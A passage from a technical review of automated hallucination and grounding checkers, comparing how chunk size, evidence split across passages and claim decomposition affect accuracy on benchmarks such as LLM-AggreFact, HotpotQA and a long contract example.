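A second method worked in the opposite direction, starting from real news articles. GPT-4 summarised a third of an article in one sentence. Tang and colleagues then deleted the sentences of that passage one at a time and had GPT-4 judge which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, which the researchers combined with 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset. When they checked samples of 40 by hand, the automatic labels agreed with their consensus in about 80% of cases, and individual annotators agreed with it in 85 to 88%.

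At a fixed threshold, the best version, MiniCheck-FT5, scored 74.7% with the synthetic examples and 59.9% without them. Part of this gap arose because the examples made the model's scores better suited to the fixed threshold. With thresholds tuned for each dataset, the results were 75.1% and 69.1%. The remaining six-point gap is larger than the difference between MiniCheck-FT5 and AlignScore.

The training teaches the model to combine sentences that are close together. The training documents average fewer than 200 words and none reaches 500, so both halves of the evidence always fit in one chunk. At test time, MiniCheck-FT5 splits longer sources into chunks of about 500 words and uses the max rule, on the assumption that one document is enough to validate each supported claim. The two passages needed for the weekend claim are 62,000 tokens apart, so they never appear in the same chunk and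 the model can't combine them.

### How large a chunk should be

Laban and colleagues tested the effect of chunk size by splitting the articles in four ways and running SummaC with two entailment models. One was trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and the other on both MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset. The table gives balanced accuracy for the version of SummaC that uses the max rule, with summaries split into sentences.

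| Article cut into | Model trained on MNLI | Model trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (whole article) | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraphs | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Pairs of sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Single sentences | 70.3 | 72.1 |

The model trained only on MNLI scores 13 to 14 points lower when it reads the whole article. Chunk size hardly affects the other model, which scores slightly higher with the whole article. Laban and colleagues recommend single sentences, partly because SummaC-Conv also does well with them. But the table shows that changing the training data can remove nearly all the harm from large chunks.

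When the summary is kept whole, smaller chunks lower the score. The better-trained model scores 72.1% on whole articles, 69.8% on paragraphs, 69.7% on sentence pairs and 68.4% on single sentences. A single sentence of the article rarely contains all the support for a summary of several sentences, so the best chunk is not enough. The same problem arises for a single claim when its evidence is spread out.

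Evidence in ScreenEval is spread out. Annotators marked an average of five relevant utterances for each supported summary sentence, although the instructions encouraged them to mark more than one. When Lattimer and colleagues varied SCALE's chunk size on these scripts, accuracy rose sharply up to 1,000 tokens, and run time fell. The gap between the model's predicted probabilities and its actual accuracy was also much smaller with chunks of 500 to 1,000 tokens than with chunks under 400. They chose 512 tokens. *MiniCheck* reports a similar effect for SummaC-ZS, which was more accurate on that paper's datasets when it read paragraphs instead of sentences, because most of the claims there depend on several sentences.

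Small chunks also separate pronouns from the names they refer to, and having more chunks creates more chances of false support under the max rule. An average ScreenEval script has 309 utterances but only 12 chunks of 512 tokens.

Large chunks cause errors for a different reason. A model trained on sentence pairs tends to treat a long text on the right subject as support for a claim, as with the summary that scored 0.91. Oukelmoun and colleagues found the same tendency in a newer encoder. When it compared whole articles with whole summaries, 83% of the summaries it flagged contained errors, but it found only 52% of the faulty ones.

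The best size therefore depends on the model. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) gave three checkers the same sources, once in full and once in five chunks. The sources came from RAGTruth, a collection of language-model answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. An ordinary entailment model did better with chunks, reaching an AUC of 0.721. AlignScore improved from 0.765 with chunks to 0.791 with the full text, and MiniCheck from 0.792 to 0.831. Both of these models had trained on longer passages than ordinary entailment data contains. Bouke's full texts were at most 1,800 tokens long, so the result supports chunks of a page or two but doesn't show how well chunks of ten pages would work.

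### HallDetect and its 31 passes

HallDetect, the system of Oukelmoun and colleagues that cuts the source at five scales, tries to avoid choosing a chunk size at all. The best supporting chunk and the best contradicting chunk can come from different scales:

claim score = max P(chunk supports claim) − max P(chunk contradicts claim)

It then combines the n claim scores with a geometric mean, the nth root of their product. If any claim scores zero or less, the answer fails. Otherwise it passes if the geometric mean is above 0.5.

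There is little evidence that contradiction scores help. When Laban and colleagues added them to SummaC-Conv, its performance rose by 0.4 and 1.0 points with two entailment models and fell by 0.4 with a third, the best of them. Those tests used news summaries, though, and contradictions may matter more in a contract with amendments.

The geometric mean is stricter than an ordinary average, but a longer answer can still pass with an invented detail that nothing in the source contradicts. Suppose one claim has no support and scores 0.05, while the others score 0.9. With four claims in total, the geometric mean is 0.44 and the answer fails. With five it is 0.505 and the answer passes, and with ten it is 0.67. HallDetect also extracts at most ten claims, so it would leave at least half of a 20-claim answer unchecked.

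The computation per claim still grows with the length of the source, despite the limit of 31 passes, because each of the five scales covers the whole source. Checking one claim against the example contract means processing 500,000 tokens, five times the length of the contract.

Even the smallest chunks of the contract, at 6,250 tokens, may be too long for the encoder. The published settings turn on truncation but don't give a cut-off. If the cut-off is 512 tokens, a common setting for this type of encoder, the model reads only the beginning of each chunk. The larger chunks would add nothing, because each one starts at the same point as one of the sixteen smallest. The 31 passes would therefore cover only 16 different passages, about 8% of the contract, and miss all five passages that the payment, weekend and subcontracting claims depend on. To cover the whole contract in chunks that fit,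 HallDetect would have to keep doubling the number of parts until it reached 256, for a total of 511 chunks per claim.

A user could raise the cut-off instead. Belyi and colleagues note that DeBERTa, the encoder family behind both Luna and HallDetect, can technically take up to 24,000 tokens. The 31 passes would then cover the contract, but even the smallest chunks would be about six times as long as the full articles in HallDetect's main test, and the paper's worked example of a "long source" has eight sentences.

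On those articles, HallDetect flagged 96 to 100% of the summaries that contained errors, depending on the language model that extracted the claims. Between 58 and 64% of its flags were correct. On TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries, at most 22% of its flags were correct. On biomedical questions, simpler methods sometimes did as well or better. Each result comes from a single run. HallDetect differs from the whole-article baseline in both chunking and claim splitting, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped.

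### LLM-AggreFact, 2024 to 2026

Most of these checkers have scores on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues assembled from ten datasets with human labels. It now has eleven, including RAGTruth. A model's leaderboard score is the unweighted mean of its balanced accuracy on each dataset. In 2024 MiniCheck-FT5, with 770 million parameters, averaged 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, and cost less than a four-hundredth as much.

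Both results are out of date. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the standings as of 15 November 2026. The top five are all "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. The leader is nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs, with an average of 79.45%, followed by Cloudflare's Clef at 79.0%. The GauntletScore system, a commercial product that combines the judgements of three models, scored 79.51%, a statistical tie with the leader. On a sample of about 3,000 claims, it also tied statistically with the strictest of its three models, a general-purpose model that read each source whole.

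On the ten original datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, 3.7 points more than MiniCheck-FT5 averaged in 2024. The table lists those datasets in order of average source length.

| Dataset | Source length in words | AlignScore | MiniCheck-FT5 | GPT-4 (2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimVerify | 1,841 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| WiCE | 1,683 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 80.4 | 87.1 |
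| TofuEval, interviews | 922 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| TofuEval, meetings | 915 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 563 | 52.4 | 69.9 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| ExpertQA | 506 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| LFQA | 380 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 89.0 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 370 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| REVEAL | 103 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 100 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 79.9 | 80.2 |

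The gains don't follow source length, and they differ widely between the two datasets with the longest sources. On WiCE, which consists of Wikipedia sentences and the web pages they cite, nimble-v4-max scores 15 points higher than MiniCheck-FT5. On ClaimVerify, which tests the answers of AI search engines, it scores only about one point higher, and a smaller MiniCheck with 355 million parameters scored 77.4% in 2024, more than nimble-v4-max does now. GPT-4 scored eight points above MiniCheck-FT5 on WiCE and seven points below it on ClaimVerify. On ExpertQA, every system in the table scores between 58 and 61%, which may reflect the labels as much as the checkers.

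Hobbs and Hinson write that their system gains most on the longest documents, by which they mean those in AggreFact-CNN. These are full-length news stories, but four other datasets have longer sources on average. AggreFact-CNN differs in the length of its claims, which are whole summaries of 58 words. It is also a small test of error detection, because only 56 of its 558 summaries are unsupported. A different verdict on one of those 56 changes the balanced accuracy by nearly a point. On WiCE, GauntletScore does almost four points worse than one of its own component models.

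### How short the test sources are

LLM-AggreFact is good evidence of how well a checker judges a claim against a page or two of text. It contains real errors made by language models and people, labelled by human annotators. But even in ClaimVerify, the average source splits into only four or five MiniCheck chunks. An error rate of 2% per chunk would produce a false acceptance rate of about 10% there, compared with nearly 100% on the contract, so a checker can do well on this benchmark and still be useless on the contract. The benchmark also does little to test joint evidence, since *MiniCheck* acknowledges that none of the datasets requires a checker to combine widely separated passages.

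RAGTruth, which supplies more than half of the benchmark's 29,320 claims, also has short sources. Bouke cut every source at 1,800 tokens, which removed almost nothing from RAGTruth but shortened about a quarter of the cases in another benchmark, RAGBench. The 90% that nimble-v4-max scores on RAGTruth is therefore a result for sources of up to about three pages. The same applies to checkers with much longer input limits if RAGTruth is their only test.

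ScreenEval has the longest sources with human labels among these tests, and it stops at 8,100 tokens because GPT-4 could take no more when Lattimer and colleagues built it. Belyi and colleagues tested their model, Luna, on longer sources, using 510 examples based on full-length commercial contracts. Compared with sources of under 5,000 tokens, Luna's performance fell by 13% on sources of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens and by 32% on longer ones. A version that gave one score per window instead of one per token fell by 21% and 44%. If these figures refer to AUC, the measure the paper uses elsewhere for the same data, a checker that scored 0.80 on the shortest sources would score about 0.54 on the longest, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

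The direction of these results agrees with the arithmetic for the max rule, and the advantage of token scores suggests that scattered evidence causes some of the loss. The size of the loss is much less certain. The labels came from GPT-4-turbo and may be less reliable on long contracts. Only 78 of the examples exceed 16,000 tokens, and about 6% of the legal answers in the dataset contain an error. At that rate, the result for the longest contracts depends on about five faulty answers.

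## Controlled experiments on evidence divided between passages

Luna performed worse on long contracts, which have both more chunks and more scattered evidence than short ones. Because tests on real documents change both at once, several research groups have built experiments that keep the claim fixed and change only which passages the checker reads or where in the text the evidence lies.

### One passage or two

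Kumar studied a filter that removes weak search results before a language model writes an answer from the rest. An entailment model scores each passage, and the filter drops those with low scores. Since there is no answer to check yet, rules turn the question into a statement with a gap, so "Who directed Inception?" becomes "a person directed Inception". In a second version, Kumar filled the gap with the correct answer to find the best result the method could reach.

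Many of the questions came from *HotpotQA* (2018), a dataset in which most questions draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs. One asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A reader has to learn from the paragraph about the film that she was Shirley Temple, then look up Temple's career. These are called bridge questions. Each comes with ten paragraphs, two relevant and eight distractors.

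Kumar used AUC, where guessing gives 0.5, to measure how well the entailment scores separate relevant text from distractors. Kumar also ran the test on SQuAD for comparison, because each SQuAD question can be answered from one paragraph. These are the results with the correct answer filled in.

| Questions | What the model reads at once | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, two paragraphs needed | One paragraph | 0.664 |
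| HotpotQA, two paragraphs needed | Two paragraphs | 0.881 |
| SQuAD, one paragraph needed | One paragraph | 0.951 |

The model works well when one passage contains all the evidence. Its low scores for single HotpotQA paragraphs are also reasonable, because a paragraph about Temple's career doesn't establish that she played Corliss Archer.

Premises with two paragraphs might score higher than those with one only because they are longer. To rule this out, Kumar compared premises that all had two paragraphs.

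| Premise | Average length | Average support probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both relevant paragraphs | 148 words | 0.540 |
| One relevant paragraph and one distractor | 172 words | 0.127 |
| Two distractors | 198 words | 0.025 |

The longest premises scored lowest. This is expected when a claim depends on two paragraphs together, since adding the second relevant paragraph helps but adding the same amount of irrelevant text doesn't.

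Most single paragraphs still failed when the threshold was lowered. At 0.10, the lowest value Kumar tried, only 16% of the paragraphs containing the answer passed. The control for model size is weaker because it used only 200 pairs and three models from the same family. Models with 44, 184 and 435 million parameters reached AUCs of 0.590, 0.668 and 0.543, but the sample is too small to rank them. A large language model might score higher on single paragraphs, but possibly only because it learned during training who played Corliss Archer, and a grounding check shouldn't rely on that.

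*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) examined 100 of HotpotQA's bridge questions and found that only 27 required two paragraphs. The question about *Kiss and Tell* was not one of them. Only one actress in its ten paragraphs held a government position, so a reader can guess the answer without the paragraph about the film. But supporting a claim takes more evidence than guessing an answer, and Temple's paragraph doesn't show that she played the part. The problem is therefore more serious for tests of question answering than for Kumar's entailment scores.

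Kumar's condition with the correct answer filled in and two paragraphs in the premise is the closest to checking a finished claim, and it reached 0.881. Even in this condition, the claim is always true and only the passages change, so the result can't measure how often the model would accept a false answer.

A good AUC also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Without the correct answer filled in, the model reached an AUC of 0.811 on pairs drawn from the top five search results, but its highest-scoring pair was the right one only 44% of the time. Filtering passages by their individual scores reduced accuracy. A small language model answered 47% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with all five retrieved passages, but only 34% after the low-scoring ones were removed. Filtering by pair scores was no better than not filtering.

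The search step had a similar weakness. On bridge questions, embedding similarity separated distractors from the paragraph that the question points to with an AUC of 0.927, but from the paragraph with the answer with an AUC of only 0.796. The definition needed for the weekend claim would be hard to find for the same reason.

### Asking about one step at a time

*MuSiQue* (2021) builds each question by chaining simple ones, so that the answer to one step is a name that appears in the next. The dataset lists every step with the paragraph that answers it, which made it possible to test a remedy. Kumar used the entailment model to find the paragraph that supports a later step, and changed only the text from which the hypothesis was made.

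| Hypothesis made from | AUC |
|---|---|
| The original question | 0.546 |
| A sub-question that a language model wrote from the question alone | 0.533 |
| A sub-question that a language model wrote from the question and the top search result | 0.637 |
| The ideal sub-question, with earlier answers filled in | 0.840 |
| The ideal sub-question and its own answer | 0.936 |

With the original question, the model was barely better than guessing. With ideal sub-questions, it scored 0.840 and did well on two-, three- and four-step questions. That score is a ceiling, because an ideal sub-question already contains the result of the earlier steps. Sub-questions generated by a seven-billion-parameter model achieved 31% of the possible gain. They helped only when the top search result was relevant, and only on two-step questions, where the score reached 0.710. On longer questions, it stayed at about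 0.56. Kumar prompted for a single follow-up question, so a system that asks for one step after another might do better, but Kumar didn't test this.

The weekend claim shows why the sub-question has to come from the source. Nothing in the claim suggests looking up what "Service Hours" means. Only the fault clause raises that question, because it sets the deadline in those terms, so a system that splits the claim without reading the contract can't generate it.

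### Finished answers with part of the evidence missing

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, used HotpotQA to test checkers on finished answers. Each case has a question, an answer and about five passages. The evidence is either complete, missing a necessary fact, merely on the same subject, or irrelevant. In a further group of cases, they changed the answer so that the evidence contradicts it. The checker has to decide whether the answer is supported, refuted or lacks sufficient evidence. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, where F1 combines precision and recall.

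| How the checker uses the passages | Macro-F1 | F1 on supported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each separately and takes the highest score | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Reads all of them together | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Scores each separately and applies a learned rule | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The max rule is probably less weak than the first row suggests, because this version takes the highest probability for each of the three verdicts, and nearly every case includes an irrelevant passage that the model can label neutral with high confidence. A baseline that measured only word overlap did slightly better, with a macro-F1 of 0.61.

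The learned rule did as well as reading the passages together, even though it never compares one passage with another. The training labels make this possible. Qiu and colleagues labelled each necessary fact as support even when it wasn't enough by itself, so the rule may largely be counting supporting passages. Counting works if most answers need two facts, but the rule, like any that adds up scores, can count a repeated passage twice. It also benefited from search scores that partly reflected how the test was built, and its macro-F1 fell to 0.84 without them.

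The learned rule beat GPT-4o by 0.90 to 0.73 on the constructed test, but it did much worse on HaluBench, a dataset with longer, more natural answers. There, its F1 for detecting bad answers was 0.33, against 0.74 for GPT-4o. A high score on artificially incomplete evidence may therefore not carry over to the errors that language models make. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) raises the same concern about fact-checking datasets, because how researchers construct the "insufficient" cases determines what a checker can learn from them.

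Checkers also accept claims after the evidence for them has been deleted from real web pages, the opposite error from the one Kumar found. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) selected supported claims from WiCE that need at least two sentences of the source, then deleted sentences so that no set sufficient to support the claim remained. AlignScore still accepted 82% of the claims it had accepted with the full page, and MiniCheck-FT5 still accepted 63% of its own. The paper's own checkers, trained on claims that link several facts, still accepted between 46% and 55%.

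Under the max rule, a checker has to make one of these two errors. The ordinary entailment model in Kumar's experiments mostly rejected claims that rest on joint evidence, while these dedicated grounding checkers often accept such claims when half the evidence is missing. The second error is harder to notice because the checkers seem to handle joint evidence well when it is complete.

### Grouping related segments before scoring

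If two passages support a claim only together, a system can try to put them in the same chunk before the entailment model reads them. Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, do this with a graph of similar segments:

1. Split long documents into segments, and drop sentences that a set of rules classifies as non-factual, such as questions and opinions.
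2. Compute an embedding for each segment, and link two segments if the distance between them is no greater than the average distance over all pairs.
3. Find the shortest path between every two segments, and count how many of these paths use each link. Links with high counts act as bridges between clusters.
4. Start with each segment in its own group. Go through the links from the highest count to the lowest, and merge the two groups that a link connects if together they have at most 1,024 tokens.
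5. Score each group with an entailment model, and average the scores, giving more weight to groups that a separate model rates as more relevant to the answer.

If rₖ is the relevance of group k, the final score is

score = Σₖ (rₖ / Σⱼ rⱼ) × P(group k supports the answer)

The answer passes if the score is above 0.4.

To test the method, Yang and Huang built HotPotQA-Derived, a dataset of 72,391 examples, from bridge questions. A language model wrote false answers at three levels of difficulty, ranging from a wrong name of the right kind to correct facts wrongly combined. For the test, they paired each question at random with either its correct answer or a false one, so guessing is right half the time.

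| Entailment model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.9% | 82.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 80.6% | 85.6% |

On its own, HHEM did little better than guessing, but with grouping it slightly outperformed GPT-4o, which scored 81.2%. MiniCheck had less to gain because it had already been trained to combine sentences. TrueTeacher, a much larger model with 11 billion parameters, fell slightly in accuracy on the hardest questions, from 81.1% to 80.2%. On the same questions, removing only the grouping step from the HHEM version lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 63.1%.

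This is good evidence that a small model benefits from reading several passages together. It is weaker evidence that the graph selects the right ones, because Yang and Huang didn't compare it with random groups of the same size. The paragraphs in Kumar's HotpotQA sample average 75 to 100 words, so a group of 1,024 tokens can hold about eight of the ten supplied with each question. With a source that short, almost any grouping would often include both relevant paragraphs in the same group.

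The 100,000-token contract would fill at least 98 groups, which creates two difficulties. First, each segment belongs to only one group, and the grouping doesn't depend on the claim. Dozens of clauses may use the definition of Service Hours, but only a few of them can be in the same group as the definition. Second, the weighted average can give the right group too little weight. Suppose that group has a relevance of 0.9 and the other 97 have 0.02 each. The right group then gets 32% of the weight. If the other groups give no support, the answer fails the 0.4 threshold even when the right group supports it completely.

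The method also does badly on tables. On RAGTruth answers based on structured data, it detected faulty answers with an F1 of 41.0, compared with about 78 for flagging every answer. Yang and Huang suggest that similarity between segments doesn't capture the relation between a field and its value. Price schedules in contracts often contain such data.

One of their own examples shows that combining passages can also raise the score of a conclusion that is plausible but doesn't follow from them. Separately, the statements "CityA is a capital city" and "CityA is a city of CountryA" get support probabilities of 0.03 and 0.12 for the claim that CityA is the capital of CountryA. Together they get 0.63, even though they don't establish the claim, since CityA could be the capital of a province.

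### Related facts that don't support the claim

Liu and Zhao studied this problem in 400 memories that AI agents had written, each citing the passages it was based on. They first judged each memory against the cited passages alone, and then against those passages plus up to 12 more that a keyword search had found in the earlier conversation.

The citations alone were insufficient for 42.5% of the memories in one dataset and 51% in the other. In both, the wider history supported about 60% of these memories. A checker that reads too few passages can therefore reject many valid statements. Of the 201 memories that their citations did support, 39 needed several passages together.

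Liu and Zhao then had three language models decide which memories to accept. All three accepted more of the rescued memories when given the wider history. Gemma, for example, accepted 96% of them instead of 58%. But the models were poor at rejecting the 78 memories that remained unsupported.

| What the model received | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited passages | 84.6% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
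| Wider history | 80.8% | 76.9% | 89.7% |
| Wider history and a list of everything the memory asserts | 76.9% | 59.0% | 88.5% |

The table gives the share of unsupported memories that each model accepted. Even with an explicit list of what to check, the models accepted between 59 and 89%. For two of the models, adding more passages without the list increased the share. The test included only 78 unsupported memories, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the high overall rates are not in doubt. Liu and Zhao found no statistically significant improvement for Qwen.

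To find the cause, they built 70 sets of four matched cases. In each set, a memory is either valid or invalid, and the relevant facts are either close together or spread over several passages. All four cases have the same distractors and are padded to the same length, so the amount of text can't explain a difference between them. When the facts were spread out, Qwen detected only 9% of the invalid memories, or 11% with the list of assertions.

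Qwen treated the presence of related facts as evidence of a connection between them, but it had no general difficulty with distant evidence. When Liu and Zhao deleted everything that supported a valid memory, Qwen switched to rejecting it in 88 to 100% of cases, depending on the prompt. Deleting only redundant passages never reversed a verdict. Qwen also rejected most invalid memories when unrelated text of the same length replaced the related facts.

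For example, in one conversation from the audit, Tim says he is now learning the violin, and elsewhere that he has played the piano for about four months. The agent wrote that Tim had been learning the violin for about four months. Both details are in the source, but the four months refer to the piano. A checker that reads all the passages together can connect them correctly, but it may still fail to.

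Splitting each memory into separate claims made the models miss more unsupported relations. On another set of 512 memories, Qwen detected 61% of unsupported relations when it judged each memory as a whole, but only 17% when it judged the claims one by one. Gemma's rate fell from 94% to zero and Llama's from 60% to zero. A stricter check, in which Gemma answered detailed questions about who did what, caught 97.5% of the unsupported relations but accepted only 21% of the valid memories that needed several passages.

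### Extra true details can cause rejection

Asking a model to check more details can also make it reject valid statements. Liu and Zhao took memories they knew to be supported and, without changing the memories, added up to four true details to the list the model had to check. With four extra details, Qwen's acceptance rate fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, although its support scores fell for nearly every memory. Llama's rate fell from 97.4% to 35.5%, and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%.

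The drop is too large to come from ordinary errors adding up. If each extra detail had an independent 5% chance of causing a false alarm, four extra details would reduce Llama's acceptance rate to about 79%. The actual drops correspond to a 22% chance per detail for Llama and 59% for Gemma.

The experiment's design may explain part of this result. The added details came from other memories of the same conversation, but the passages given to the model didn't change, so the model was right to reject the list if those passages didn't support an added detail. The result is still a reason to be cautious about asking a judge for one verdict on a long list of claims, and about assuming that a more detailed prompt makes the judge more accurate.

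Both kinds of error affected later answers. On questions designed to depend on a memory, replacing the correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing a required memory raised it by 93 to more than 99 points.

### From divided evidence to long sources

All of these experiments vary which evidence is present or where it is, and most use short texts. Kumar's two-paragraph premises average at most 198 words. In Liu and Zhao's test of 512 memories, the inputs average under 400 tokens. Lei and colleagues used longer web pages, averaging about 1,700 words. None of the studies kept the evidence the same while lengthening the source from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, so they can't show how quickly a checker gets worse as the source gets longer.

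The controlled experiments help to explain why the max rule would do worse on longer documents. Lei and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate how many connected facts each supported sentence in RAGTruth answers relies on. Between 49 and 57% of the sentences needed at least two, depending on the task. In a document of one or two pages, both facts usually fit into the same chunk. In a longer document with the same chunk size, they are more likely to be in different chunks. A sentence the max rule handles well in the short document can then become one it can't handle, even though the sentence is no harder to understand.

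Kumar's results suggest that an entailment model would score the weekend claim as much better supported when given both the fault clause and the definition than when given either one alone. But the experiments supply the two passages, while a working system has to find them among 286 chunks or, like RT4CHART, have a judge re-read the whole source.

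## Ablations: splitting the answer into claims

Claim decomposition changes the statement a checker judges, whereas the experiments on divided evidence changed the passages it reads. Most of the evidence on whether decomposition helps comes from ablations, in which researchers run a system with and without one of its stages.

Sewon Min and colleagues made the method popular in 2023 with FActScore, a system for scoring biographies written by ChatGPT. It breaks a biography into atomic facts (short sentences with one piece of information each), checks each one against Wikipedia, and reports the share it finds supported. A share is more informative than a single verdict because a biography is rarely all true or all false.

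### From a sentence to a list of claims

A checker can't judge "They must respond within four hours" until it knows who must respond, and to what, so splitting an answer into claims also means restoring their context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a system called Claimify that does both. It first drops anything in a sentence that nobody could verify, such as an opinion. It then uses the question and the neighbouring sentences to work out what ambiguous words like "they" or "next year" mean. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning, it sets the whole sentence aside. Finally, it splits what is left into claims that stand alone, with any inferred context in brackets.

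Splitting the answer into shorter claims frees some room for the source, but a long source still requires another method as well. In a 512-token window, replacing a 150-token question and answer with a 20-token claim leaves 492 tokens for the source instead of 362. The example contract then fills 204 windows instead of 277, but the checker has to go through all the windows again for every claim.

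Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags. It contains two claims, but it could be split further, into claims such as "California exists". *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. If one date is wrong, the same text scores 95% when split into 20 claims and 97% when split into 33.

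*CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example of a three-part claim in which strong evidence for two parts leads the model to overlook a contradiction of the third. Judging the parts separately exposes the error if one refuted part is enough to refute the whole claim, but a majority vote over the parts would hide it again. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same failure where its splitting model had left a complex statement whole and the checker accepted it on partial evidence.

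### The same checkers with and without splitting

*MiniCheck* tested splitting sentences into claims on its benchmark of ten datasets. A language model split each sentence, typically into two to four facts, and the sentence passed only if the document supported all of them. One dataset already consisted of atomic facts, so it was not split. The table gives average balanced accuracy.

| Checker | Whole sentences | Split into facts |
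|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.6 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa version | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 64.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1 | 58.8 |

Splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and the cost of running the test set from $107 to $212. The paper advises against splitting until it brings a clear gain in accuracy. The paper's own models are a special case, though, because they are trained to consider every fact in a sentence at once. Balanced accuracy can also stay level while the errors change, since splitting may catch more false details but also reject more true sentences, because every part must pass.

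In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer models on a cleaned version of the benchmark and a dataset of claims that need several facts. They used GPT-4.1 for the splitting. None of the ten checkers' macro-F1 scores changed by more than half a point. GPT-5.2 went from 86.1 to 85.9 and MiniCheck from 80.7 to 80.8.

Restoring context made little difference either. In the *MiniCheck* test, rewriting changed between 11 and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, yet GPT-4's average stayed the same and MiniCheck-FT5 lost 0.6 points. This is probably because the benchmark supplies the right document with each claim, so a model can guess who "she" is. A search engine given only "she" lacks the name it needs to find that document. According to *MiniCheck*, restored context should matter for retrieval, and splitting may still be necessary to find evidence even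 where it isn't necessary to judge it. These results therefore apply to claims already paired with a short document. Checking a contract also requires finding the relevant passage, which is harder.

### When each claim gets its own evidence

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested the whole process, including a separate search of Wikipedia or Google for every claim. It compared the splitting methods from FActScore, the WiCE dataset and VeriScore, the last of which extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the paper's datasets, with single sentences from WiCE and short ChatGPT answers from FELM.

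| Text and checker | No splitting | Best splitting method | Worst splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 54.8 | 56.9 | 52.2 |
| WiCE, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 80.0 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| FELM, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| FELM, GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and harm strong ones. The choice of splitting method matters at least as much. FActScore's method, which produces the most claims, was the best for AlignScore on WiCE and the worst in the other three rows.

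Their explanation is a trade-off. Let A be the checker's accuracy on a text of a given complexity, e the chance of a retrieval error in a single search, and E the combined chance of a splitting error or an error in one of the many searches. Splitting helps if

A(claims) × (1 − E) > A(whole text) × (1 − e)

Suppose e is 3% and E is 10%. A weak checker that is right 70% of the time on whole sentences and 85% on claims improves from 0.68 to 0.77. A strong checker that is right 90% of the time on whole sentences and 93% on claims falls from 0.87 to 0.84. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two error rates, so the formula explains the pattern but can't predict whether splitting will help a particular system.

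They tested the trade-off by joining one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and splitting each text into a fixed number of claims. For a single sentence, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. This is good evidence that long answers benefit from moderate splitting, but it doesn't show whether splitting helps with long sources, because the test did not vary the length of the sources.

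Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, separated the effect of splitting from that of matching evidence to claims. They split 399 Twitter rumours into parts. Annotators marked the passages in news articles that bear on each part and judged the part true, false or unverified. The language model Qwen3-14B judged whether the whole rumour was true.

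| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour, all evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, all evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with Qwen's verdicts, all evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |
| Parts with Qwen's verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |

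Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only if each part comes with its own evidence and a reliable verdict. The second condition is hard to meet, because those verdicts are what the checker is supposed to produce. With Qwen's own verdicts and matched evidence, the score was 0.03 higher than without splitting, but it varied by about as much between runs. The clearer result is that splitting works badly when the same evidence is repeated for each part and the verdicts are imperfect. Giving a judge the whole contract again for each claim resembles that condition. Retrieving evidence for each claim resembles the matched-evidence condition, as long as the search does as well as the annotators did.

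*Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no sub-questions lowered performance, because some of the questions were about side issues and the model's reasoning shifted towards them.

### Claims that go missing

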